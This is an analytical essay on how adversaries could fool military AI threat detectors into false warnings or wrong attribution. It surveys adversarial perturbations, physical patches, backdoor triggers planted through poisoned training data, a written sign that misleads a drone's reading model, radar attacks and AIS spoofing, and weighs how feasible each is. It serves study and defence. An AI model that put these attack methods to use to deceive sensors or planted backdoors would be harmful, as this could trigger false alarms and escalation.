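# Deceiving AI threat detectors into false warnings and false blame

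## Threat detectors and the ways they can be wrong

Armed forces have always had to judge, on thin evidence, whether something coming towards them is hostile, and software now does much of this work. A threat detector is any system that uses sensor data or reports to classify something as hostile or identify an attacker. Examples include a radar console that marks a track as an incoming missile, a program that picks out tanks in satellite images, and a monitoring tool that links a computer network intrusion to a foreign intelligence service. Some of these systems follow rules written by engineers, while others use machine learning, in which a model derives its own rules from many labelled examples.

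Every threat detector makes mistakes, and an adversary can try to cause a particular one. Camouflage and stealth hide a real threat. An adversary can also try to make a detector report an attack that is not happening, or blame a state that did not attack, in the hope that a commander or a government will act on the error. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an adversary deliberately fooled a military AI into a false warning. Concern about the possibility draws on laboratory work on fooling models, a history of unintended false warnings, and a good deal of reasoning that connects the two. How far that reasoning holds depends a lot on what the detectors do.

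### One contact, from sensor to recommendation

Suppose a coastal radar picks up an aircraft at night, a hundred kilometres out and heading inland. It has no flight plan, and nobody aboard answers the radio. Before anyone shoots it down or lets it pass, the contact goes through a chain of steps: sensing, detection, classification, a judgement of intent, attribution, and a recommended response.

Radars, cameras, microphones and satellites do the sensing, and this hardware is changing fast. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the US Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its Defense Support Program, which watched for missile launches, and is preparing to field a new architecture. Satellites may soon track aircraft too. Novelly (2026), in *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts*,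 describes contracts awarded to Rocket Lab, STR and a company that officials did not name. More sensors produce more data than people can watch, which is the main argument for using AI to analyze it.

Detection means deciding whether something is there. For the aircraft, this requires separating a real echo from weather, birds and sea clutter. Classification then assigns a type, such as airliner, fighter or drone. Modern AI is strongest at this step because a type is usually visible in the data. Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI effort, began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. By 2024 the US Army wanted AI-enabled defences against small drones, Albon (2024) reports in *For Replicator 2, Army wants AI-enabled counter-drone tech*. AI's skill at classification has not obviously made strikes more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi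 (2026) found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia reduced harm.

The next step is to judge intent, such as whether the aircraft is attacking or lost. Software can help by flagging behaviour that departs from the usual pattern. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, suggest that such anomaly detection could one day help predict the deployment of nuclear weapons or preparations for an invasion. Attribution means identifying whose aircraft it is. A radar contact's type and point of departure are often enough to establish this, and may be so before anyone has judged intent. The order is different in cyber defence, where automated tools score network traffic and log entries for signs of an intrusion within seconds, but analysts can take months to work out who was behind it.

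The last step is to recommend an action, such as sending up a fighter to look, broadcasting a warning or firing. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) points out that most military AI is decision support of this kind, which leaves the decision to people. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies and which grew out of the 2017 project. It combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Pentagon officials say that its users increased from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, and that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).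 Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*), and the US Coast Guard is pursuing it (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

This consolidation can make deception harder to notice. When ten tools examine ten streams of data separately, a forged signal in one stream may conflict with the other nine, and an analyst can see the disagreement. A fused picture may show that disagreement or hide it. Wehsener and colleagues think hiding it is a real danger because analysts and policymakers often see only the output, and cannot tell which data went into it or whether someone manipulated them. An early error also affects later steps. If the classifier mislabels the night aircraft as a fighter, the software that recommends a response will assume it is one.

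### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors produce a numerical score rather than a yes or no. The score rises as the data look more like the threat examples engineers used to build the system. Operators choose a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds it.

Two rates describe the result. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts that set one off. Take an imaginary detector that examines 1,020 contacts, of which 20 are attackers and 1,000 are harmless, and run it at three different thresholds:

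| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Harmless contacts ignored | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 200 | 800 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 4 | 50 | 950 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 990 | 50% | 1% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and produces more false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. The same detector cannot improve on both counts just by moving the line; for that it needs better sensors or a better model, so that attackers and harmless contacts receive scores that overlap less. (At the middle setting 50 of the 66 alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, because harmless contacts are so much more common than attacks.)

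Military planners know this trade-off well. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 111-page US document on missile warning from 2011, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. The document divides warning into detection, discrimination (sorting threatening events from the rest) and notification. It states that operators can adjust how each stage affects the rate of false reports, but can never bring that rate to zero. Short-range missiles in a regional war arrive within minutes, so commanders there adopted what the document calls "assured" warning, which provides the fastest possible report but produces more false ones. Warning of a nuclear attack on North America, by contrast, has to be unambiguous. Hayes says newer procedures may have replaced the 2011 text, but the reasons for treating the two cases differently still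 apply.

A forger can more easily trigger a false warning in a system with a low threshold, because a harmless contact needs less alteration to cross it. Regional missile warning should therefore be easier to trigger falsely than strategic warning. But a false regional warning may also achieve less, since officers who often receive false reports presumably learn to treat the first one as provisional.

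Fear also affects alarm thresholds, because a government that fears a surprise attack more than an embarrassing mistake will accept more false alarms. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that worry about missing a stealthy or very fast strike can drive states to adopt more AI and autonomy. Wehsener and colleagues describe that worry in the Russian military and in the Chinese military, where they trace it to the Sino-Soviet split. Outsiders cannot check whether either country has tuned its systems to accept more false alarms.

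Engineers measure all these false-alarm rates on ordinary contacts, such as solar glare. A deceiver studies the detector and picks the input most likely to fool it, so a rate of 1% on ordinary traffic does not show how often a deliberate attempt would work.

### Missed attack, false alarm, wrong culprit

The table covers two kinds of error, the missed attack and the false alarm. It leaves out misattribution, in which an attack took place but the detector, or the people using it, named the wrong attacker. If an agency raises the threshold of evidence for naming an attacker, it will more often have to say that it does not know who was responsible, but it will not miss more attacks.

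False alarms are common in the history of warning systems, and they can happen without any deception, as they did in 1983 and 2003. In September 1983, a new, partly automated Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the United States would start a war with five missiles, and did not report an attack. According to Messmer, the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Messmer also writes that in 2003 the US Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft, even though human operators were in the loop.

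Anyone who can wait will discover that a warning of a missile attack was false when no missiles arrive. Waiting won't expose misattribution in the same way, because the damage is real and the anger is justified even when the wrong state is blamed. I think misattribution is therefore the more dangerous error when there is time to think, and a false alarm is more dangerous when there isn't.

### Why "hostile" is harder to recognise than "tank"

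A tank is a physical object, so people who look at a clear photograph of one will agree on what it shows. Engineers can therefore have people label a million photographs and train a model on them. If the model makes a mistake, a better photograph shows it.

Whether something is hostile is a judgement that a camera cannot record directly. US rules of engagement, the standing orders on when forces may shoot, distinguish a hostile act from hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others it protects. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force. A commander who finds either may respond in self-defence. Both findings are legal judgements, and a finding of hostile intent is also a prediction about what someone else has decided to do. An aircraft flying at night may carry a bomb, a smuggler, a defector or a pilot whose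 radio has failed, and its radar track could be identical in each case.

Warning systems avoid this difficulty by using criteria other than motive. In the missile-warning document that Hayes analyses, for example, a launch counts as a "missile threat" if it could potentially threaten North America, US forces, allies or national security interests, and the sorting relies on characteristics such as direction and location. That definition is sensible for a system with only minutes to work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) similarly separates detecting a launch, which AI may do effectively, from judging whether it is a genuine threat, which depends on political and military context that the system may lack.

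A model would need examples to learn the context, and there are very few. Su and colleagues report a common concern that the world has had too few nuclear crises to train a model on. Messmer adds that peacetime data differ from crisis data, so a model that performs well in peacetime may misread a crisis. Engineers can fall back on simulated attacks, exercises, or records of what earlier operators called hostile. These are useful, but each reflects somebody's idea of an attack, which an adversary can study. Anomaly detection avoids the shortage of attack examples by learning only what is normal. But an unusual troop movement isn't necessarily a sign of attack, since many harmless events are also unusual.

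### What nuclear warning uses now, and what people propose

A false alarm would matter most in nuclear early warning, and claims about AI need the most care there, partly because "AI" can refer to different kinds of systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) opens by stating that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, which is true if AI includes hand-written rules. Such rules give the same answer to the same input every time, and an engineer can trace why. Messmer explains that neural networks, the usual form of machine learning, provide less assurance of both consistency and traceability. A convincing false signal can fool either kind of system, but attacks that exploit quirks in what a model has learned work only against machine learning.

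US early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results, according to Agahi. US policy requires that two independent systems, such as an infrared satellite and a ground radar, each indicate an attack. In 2023, it was unclear to Wehsener and colleagues how much the United States or any other country used machine learning in early warning. In 2024, the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would reduce false alarms by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks.

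Other uses are still proposals. In two that Agahi describes, AI would compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or monitor sensor readings for signs that a sensor has broken. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will enter US nuclear systems first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

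The most ambitious proposal came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a call for bids, closed on 24 September 2026, for software that fuses live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports into a single view of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) explains that operators need it because they face fast objects, short timelines and unclear data. The software should detect and classify events, attribute them by "assigning events to specific threat actors", and show new data within five seconds, ideally two. Its alerts may go to an analyst or feed an automated workflow. One product would therefore cover nearly the whole chain that the night aircraft went through. The software must also provide confidence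 scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, all of which an operator would want when suspecting a forgery. The call describes what DIU wants and is not evidence that anyone has fielded such a system.

The public evidence on Russia and China is weaker than confident summaries suggest. Wehsener and colleagues write that the Russian military uses AI data analysis mainly for early warning, but the footnote to that sentence leads to a news story about nuclear torpedoes. They also write that Perimetr, Russia's secretive system for retaliating after a nuclear strike, probably relies on AI-driven software to recognise such a strike. For China, they point to research and to satellites with AI chips that could be used for early warning in future.

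Keeping machine learning out of nuclear systems would not fully contain the problem. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace-research institute, Chernavskikh and Palayer note that the same US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. They also warn that machine-learning systems are particularly susceptible to attacks on their integrity, which could lead to critical errors in threat assessment.

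### Induced false alarms

An induced false alarm occurs when someone deliberately causes a threat detector to report a threat that does not exist.

Evasion has the opposite aim, which is to keep the detector from warning of a real attack. The term can mislead, because machine-learning researchers use "evasion attack" for any manipulated input to a finished model, whether it causes a missed threat or a false alarm. Shaza Arif uses it in that wide sense in a December 2025 article in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence journal, to distinguish such inputs from poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from. Arif also argues that decisions based on corrupted data could unintentionally escalate a conflict, but the article gives no incident in which that happened. A single flaw in a model may serve both aims, but showing that a tank can pass for a truck does not by itself prove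 the reverse.

An induced false alarm is one that someone deliberately deceives a detector into raising, which excludes honest errors and propaganda aimed only at people. A faked video of a missile launch that frightens the public is a lie, but it is not an induced false alarm because no machine has raised an alarm. Software that reads live video and intelligence reports could take in the same fake, however. If the video's makers intended that and the software reports a launch, it is an induced false alarm.

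A decoy tank that draws fire counts as deceiving a detector, because the detector reports a tank where someone has deliberately placed a plywood or rubber imitation. The detector need not be flawed, since a good decoy looks like a tank to anyone. But decoys are usually used in a war that both sides already know they are fighting, where they make the enemy waste a missile and perhaps protect a real tank nearby. So although their success is decent evidence that false targets work in the field, it does little to show that anyone could start a war with one.

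In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the climbing airliner for an attacking F-14. This was not an induced false alarm, because nobody had set out to make the airliner look like a fighter. If a third party had fed the ship false signals to cause the mistake, it would have been one, but the crew's consoles might have looked the same, since they don't show what causes a false alarm. Investigators with no reason to suspect deception will attribute such an event to malfunction or human error. The lack of known cases is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it first seems, though it is the only evidence available.

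An exercise staged to look like an invasion is hard to classify. The tanks and radio traffic are real, and each sensor and classifier reports correctly, so any error is in the judgement of intent. If the exercising government wants its neighbour's warning system to report an imminent invasion, and has no plan to invade, the alarm meets the definition. If the neighbour misreads a routine exercise, the alarm is an honest error. If the government is undecided, and would invade if the neighbour looked weak enough, the threat is real and the alarm is not false. The classification therefore depends on what a few people in a foreign capital have decided, or perhaps have yet to decide. Egypt used the same ambiguity in 1973 for the opposite purpose, to hide a real attack. Its army held repeated exercises along the Suez Canal, and in October Israeli intelligence mistook the attack for another exercise.

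## Inputs built to make a model see a threat

A rubber tank or a staged exercise deceives a detector by looking like a real threat, and it can fool people the same way. An adversarial input instead exploits a flaw in a trained model to make it give a wrong answer. It can be an object, image or signal, and a person who looks at it may notice nothing, or only an odd pattern. Most research on such inputs is about hiding things from a model. There is much less published evidence on using them to cause false alarms, where the model detects a threat that isn't there.

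### Why a small change can be enough

An image classifier uses the brightness of each pixel in a picture to compute a score for each of its classes, then reports the class with the highest score. Every possible picture corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The model divides this space into regions, such as "truck" and "missile launcher", and the surfaces where the regions meet are its decision boundaries. Training puts the boundaries in sensible places around the training pictures, but does not ensure that they are sensible in the rest of the space, which is most of it and consists of pictures that no camera would ever take. A small change to a photograph of a truck in one of those unnatural directions is usually enough to move it across a boundary.

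Suppose, to simplify, that the launcher score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Brightening one pixel slightly then changes the score by that small amount times the pixel's weight. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one, so that every change raises the score. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with weights of similar size, this adds up 65,536 small increases. Random noise of the same strength lowers the score about as often as it raises it, so most of the changes cancel, typically leaving a net effect about 256 times that of a single pixel, the square root of the total. The designed change therefore moves the score about 256 times as far as the noise does, although a person might struggle to tell the two pictures apart. Real networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but they respond to small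 changes enough like one for the argument to hold. A detector that copes with everyday sensor noise can therefore still fail on the first deliberate attempt to fool it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a classic demonstration in which changes too faint to see made a model classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The attacker calculates the changes to raise the score that an operator reads as confidence, so a high-confidence alarm is no evidence against tampering.

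Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, state the attacker's problem in its usual form. Let x be the original image, y its correct label, f the model, δ the change, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the δ that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel,

where ε is small. Training uses the same loss but adjusts the model to make it small. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture to make it large. A computer works out the gradient, meaning the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats.

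### Missing an object, inventing one, renaming one

With that formula, any wrong answer counts as a success. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer picks a target class t and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead. This is usually harder, because the model must mistake a truck for a missile launcher, for example, and not just for any other object.

An object detector produces a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score, and reports those whose score exceeds the threshold. To hide a vehicle, an attacker has to lower the score of every box that would reveal it. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) does this with printed patterns designed to minimise the highest such score in the image. To make the detector report a vehicle where there is none, the attacker has to raise the score of at least one box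 there above the threshold and give it the right class.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) distinguishes between attacks that make a detector find nothing in a picture, attacks that fill the picture with objects that are not there, and attacks that change the labels on real objects. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) added an attack that makes detectors report extra objects of a class the attacker chooses. According to its review of earlier work, previous targeted attacks had only relabelled objects that were in the picture. The attacks in both papers alter image files, which is very different from altering what a satellite photographs.

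Relabelling may be the better way to cause a false alarm, because the threat assessment depends so heavily on the label. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) proposes software that infers an aircraft's intent from its type and movements. Under its rules, an airliner that moves as if attacking is "suspicious", while a multi-role fighter that moves the same way is probably hostile. An attacker who changed only the type could therefore change the verdict. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar error without an attacker when they mistook an airliner for a fighter.

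Relabelling a real object also leaves fewer contradictions between sensors than inventing one. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) studies the opposite deception, in which a hostile uncrewed boat is disguised as a fishing or sailing craft. It points out that hiding the boat from a camera leaves a radar track with no matching picture, whereas both sensors still detect a boat if it is disguised. By the same reasoning, a real yacht that the camera labels as an attack craft has a matching radar track, while a phantom boat on camera has none.

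### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a complete copy of the model and can calculate the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no copy, so they train a substitute model, design an input to fool it, and hope the same input fools the real model. If it does, researchers say the attack has transferred.

In 2022 a team at RAND, a US policy research institute, measured what missing knowledge costs an attacker. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, trained a small classifier that labelled 73% of test pictures correctly, then attacked it with different amounts of information:

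| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's internal values | 65 |
| The training data and the model's design | 63 |
| The training data only | 57 |
| The design only | 58 |
| Neither | 55 |

Even the attacker who knew nothing cut the model's accuracy to 18%. Blurring that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor weakened the attack by only 2 more points. These results suggest that secrecy is a weak defence. But the test used tiny pictures of everyday things such as cars and dogs, and the team recommended that the Pentagon repeat it on the models it actually uses. The attacks also only had to cause an error of any kind. Two models can mislabel the same picture in different ways, so attacks that aim for a specific false label should transfer less well than these figures suggest.

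*AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) warns that an adversary who obtains a working copy of a NATO model could develop and test attacks against it offline. Failed attempts during this testing would not alert anyone.

### Tampering before the model is finished

In data poisoning, the attacker plants a flaw during training instead of looking for one in the finished model. In the version most useful to a deceiver, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a printed pattern, to some of the training pictures and gives those pictures a false label. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training that minimises the sum of the loss on clean pictures with their true labels and the loss on triggered pictures with the attacker's labels. A model that does well on both passes ordinary tests and goes wrong only when the trigger appears, a flaw researchers call a backdoor.

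A backdoor would suit an induced false alarm because the deceiver could choose when the alarm sounds. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) trained detectors to draw a false box around the trigger whenever it came into view, and to give the box a class the attacker had chosen. It falsified no labels, so someone checking the training set for mislabelled pictures would have found none. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists object generation among the known effects of backdoors. Of the ten attacks that Liu and colleagues compare, seven can make objects disappear and only four can generate them. Their own attack can do both. Its trigger is an ordinary mug, which they photographed from several angles so that the backdoor would respond from different viewpoints.

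It is less clear whether anyone could do this to a military model. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO assembled a small collection of pictures of military and civilian vehicles and poisoned part of it. The attack worked only once they had tampered with a substantial share of the pictures, so they doubted it was practical. They were changing labels, not creating phantoms, although they list causing too many detections among an attacker's possible goals. They do think attackers could get in through open datasets and ready-made models, which developers of military models increasingly start from because building everything from scratch is slow and sometimes impossible. People can't realistically inspect every picture in a large open dataset.

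The TNO team also explains that if poisoning ruined a model's performance on a whole class of vehicle, testers would notice before anyone fielded the model. A trigger avoids this problem, but somebody has to carry it to where the right sensor will detect it.

### A false ship in every image

The clearest recent figures on false detections come from radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from echoes collected as an aircraft or satellite moves along its path. It works at night and through cloud, but people find the pictures hard to read, which is a good reason to use software instead. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAIPAS* that this gives attackers an opportunity. The victim probably relies on an algorithm, and the attacker has less need to be subtle because a human analyst would struggle to interpret the image anyway.

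Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attacked a model that finds ships in radar images. On clean images, the model missed 4.0% of the ships and made 0.043 false detections per image, or about one in every 23 images. On the altered images, it missed 41.3% and made 1.021 false detections per image. The most effective of the three older methods they tried produced 0.668 false detections per image. The altered images also worsened the results of several related models that were not used to design the attack.

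The experiment did not aim to induce a false alarm, though a rise of that size looks like one. The attack maximised the loss, which rises with every kind of error, so the false ships were a by-product. The researchers placed their patches according to the known positions of the ships, so they disturbed the image where ships already were and did not make a fleet appear in empty sea. In the usual scoring, a box that has slipped off a real ship counts as both a miss and a false detection, so some of the new ships may be real ones marked in the wrong place. The model also reports only ships in general, so a government would learn nothing about warships from its output, and an operator might well suspect the system before suspecting an enemy.

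The test was also entirely digital. The researchers subtracted patterns from image files. They suggest that a jamming signal could produce the same effect by combining with the real echoes, and they give an equation for this.

Other radar work also stops short of a physical test. *SRAW-Attack* bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. It fooled eight models that classify ten types of vehicle in 78.62% of cases on average, again in the white-box setting and with any wrong answer counting as success. The paper says that carrying out the attack physically "remains challenging". Lemeire and colleagues used a more realistic setup, simulating how metal reflectors around a tank would change its radar image from unknown viewing angles. A white-box attack with four reflectors fooled the model 69.1% of the time. They also reviewed earlier attacks of this kind and reported that no validated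 flight test exists and that every "physical" attack on radar recognition in the literature is a simulation.

### From the image file to the desert

Researchers have run more outdoor tests on cameras. A printed pattern must work despite the printer's limited colours and in varying sunlight, viewing angles and distances. Distance weakens the pattern most, because the fine detail that changes the model's score blurs before it reaches the sensor.

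Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet, with and without printed patches. They ran the footage through four versions of a standard detector and concluded that the physical attacks were "entirely ineffective", though they had not explored the range of conditions systematically and some of their judgements were qualitative. RAND's feasibility report, which appears to describe the same trial, is less absolute. Patches that cut detection to nearly zero in image files did confuse the models when the drone flew below about 100 feet. In one example, the software reported the single Jeep as two objects.

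More recent work has mostly confirmed how fragile these patterns are. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals using only colours their printer could reproduce, stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each vehicle with and without them. The decals never hid the vehicle in 21 pairs of photographs taken at scales that matched their simulation, but this doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. Their upper bound is 0.133, the rate at which 21 failures in a row would still have a 5% chance of happening ((1 − 0.133)^21 ≈ 0.05). The simulation had predicted a rate of 0.121, so the result is consistent both with decals that fail outdoors and with decals that work as well as predicted. One decal did succeed at closer range, outside the scales the bound covers.

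Their simulation also included a control that many studies lack, a plain decal of the same size. Against object detectors, between half and nine tenths of the apparent success came from having any decal on the vehicle.

Woo and Lee report that printed patches on real cars, filmed from 40 to 60 metres up, cut a detector's confidence to between about 20% and 75% of its normal level. Their table of physical results lists no plain patch for comparison, so the patches' design may not account for the whole drop. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for the designed one. The table's caption also cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the evidence is new. Their most useful finding may be that digital tests can rank patch placements in the wrong order for outdoor use. Patches around the car worked best in image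 files, but patches on the roof worked best outdoors.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for camouflage that covered a 1:18 scale model. Full coverage gives the attacker far more surface than a decal does, but it makes the vehicle conspicuous. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) used simulation to measure how much less effective patterns become when they are made more practical. An unrestricted pattern hid vehicles 96% of the time, and their most practical one 13%. In more realistic images the rates were 70% and 45%, but a random pattern also hid vehicles in 20% of those cases.

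The physical studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they tested different distances and different amounts of painted surface, both of which greatly affect success. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, success fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres, whereas satellites orbit hundreds of kilometres up.

### Looking for phantoms

Nearly all of this physical work is about evasion. A few experiments outside military imagery have instead tried to make a model see a chosen object that isn't there, and they show that this can work at close range. The RAND report cites a 3D-printed turtle, made by Athalye and colleagues in 2018, which a model classified as a rifle. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) produced pictures, some of them resembling logos, that detectors mistook for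 traffic signs. Between 16% and 64% of the pictures also fooled other detectors, and they still worked in front of a real camera at different angles and distances.

Some newer drones run models that can read, which may make them vulnerable to a simpler attack. In a scenario from *CHAI* (2025), a police drone searches for a missing patrol car from a written description, and an attacker puts up a sign to make it lock on to a different vehicle. This comes closest to giving a vehicle a false identity when seen from the air, and it relies more on words than on faint pixel patterns. However, making a drone follow the wrong car doesn't show that an attacker could make it falsely report a missile launcher.

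False reports can also come from intercepted speech. The RAND team altered a recording of the phrase "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward", while people heard no difference. The team needed full knowledge of the transcription model to do this, and when they played the recording over the air, background noise stopped the alteration from working.

The closest test of phantoms in radar imagery is a side result from Zhang and colleagues at RAND. They simulated small metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots in a SAR image. Reflectors on top of vehicles cut a detector's accuracy score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random across the scene had no measurable effect, so the detector did not mistake many bright spots on empty ground for vehicles. When the team searched a few images for the most damaging positions, they found them close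 to a real vehicle. The reflectors were not designed to resemble any object, so the result doesn't rule out that a design made for that purpose could create phantoms. The result is consistent with the ship study, where the false detections also came from disturbing real objects.

It is hard to find a published test in which an overhead camera or radar model reports a chosen weapon on empty ground. Hartnett and colleagues named decoys as one of an attacker's two goals. The RAND feasibility report described decoys as a way to overwhelm an enemy's analysts, but it examined only hiding and left decoys for future work. Classified programmes may have tested them, but outsiders can't know whether they have.

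### Infeasible for hiding, untested for false alarms

The RAND report makes the best case that such attacks matter little in war. It argues that an attacker needs a lot of information, and that a patch large enough to work from surveillance distance could be the size of a football field. An attacker who has broken into the network to alter images directly could do more damage in other ways. Cheaper tricks, such as ordinary camouflage, often work better. Once the defender finds an attack, retraining the model against it is easy. After the team retrained its radar model on images with reflectors, the score recovered from 32 to 56.

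The argument is strong for the problem it addresses. In one of its calculations, even if a patch hid a moving vehicle in 99% of surveillance video frames, the detector would still find it about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is enough to follow it.

For an induced false alarm, the same arithmetic favours the attacker. Someone hiding an object has to fool the detector almost all the time, but someone creating a phantom may need to fool it only once. A pattern that produced a false launcher in just 1% of frames would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in ten seconds. Apparent failures in the hiding literature are therefore less reassuring. The decal experiment could not exclude a success rate of 13%, which would be useless for hiding a convoy but quite useful to someone who could try repeatedly to cause a false alarm. The remark that an attack works only once before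 the defender adapts also matters less here, because someone who wants to set off an alarm at the height of a crisis may not plan to do it again.

Assuming that a single false detection is enough overstates the attacker's chances. At the same 1% rate per frame, a system that requires three detections in a row before raising an alarm would produce a false one in about 3 of every 10,000 ten-second clips. Both this figure and RAND's are calculated as if each frame were independent. A fixed pattern under a slowly moving camera looks nearly the same from one frame to the next, so successes would come in runs, and the true risk lies between the two figures. Readings from other sensors may also conflict with the camera's.

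False detections also get more scrutiny than missed ones. In RAND's scenario, people review only what the software reports, so a hidden vehicle can stay hidden, while a phantom goes to an analyst who sees a patterned tarpaulin. The defender then uses the false detection as a training example. A phantom is therefore most plausible where human review is weak, perhaps because the decision is fast, the image is a radar picture few people can read, or the alert feeds an automated workflow.

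RAND's argument that attackers have easier methods is stronger than its argument about success rates. Someone inside the network who wants a false alarm could write a false report without needing to perturb pixels. Hartnett and colleagues allow one exception, in which an attacker tampers with images as they pass from the service that collects them to the one that analyses them. Systems that draw on many suppliers may give attackers more opportunities to do this. An attacker outside the network could set up a decoy, which also fools the analyst. In radar, the RAND team observes, someone with the right transmitter could place false information anywhere in the scene and deceive both people and software, so they would have little reason to use noise that fools only the model.

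## False signals and fabricated reports that a working system accepts

A forged radar echo can make a system report an aircraft that doesn't exist, even though the radar received the signal correctly and the software classified it correctly. Engineers use the term "spoofing" for sending a false signal that a working receiver accepts as real. Fabricated pictures and documents can similarly deceive systems that process images and text.

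A more robust model does not solve this problem, because a detector computes its answer from its input and gives identical inputs the same answer wherever they came from. If the model correctly labels a real fighter's echo "fighter", it will give a perfect copy of that echo the same label, and retraining it to reject the copy would make it reject real fighters too. Few forgeries are perfect, though, so a defender can look for small differences between the copy and the original. The defender can also compare the signal with what another sensor picked up. Both methods depend on information that the forger overlooked or could not alter.

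### Warships that never left port

Position broadcasts are among the easiest signals to forge. Most large ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio that broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, course and speed to anyone in range. Aircraft send similar messages through a system called ADS-B. Engineers designed both systems for safety, so every ship or aircraft must be able to read every other's messages. Neither system attaches proof of who sent a message, such as the code a bank's website uses, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An AIS receiver can check that a message has the right format and arrived undamaged, but it cannot check whether the ship named in the message sent it.

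In February 2021, tracking sites showed nine Swedish warships apparently on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, by the data analyst Bjorn Bergman for Global Fishing Watch, describes a pattern specific to the false tracks. Bergman found it in AIS message data that a ship's plotter doesn't display, then searched a global database for the same pattern. Nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels had matching stretches of track between August 2020 and July 2021.

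For 15 of those vessels, from seven countries, he could compare the track with a satellite image taken at the same time. None of the images showed a ship where the suspect messages placed one. Images did show the same vessels when they sent normal messages, so the satellites are unlikely to have missed them. The other tracks are still only suspected to be false.

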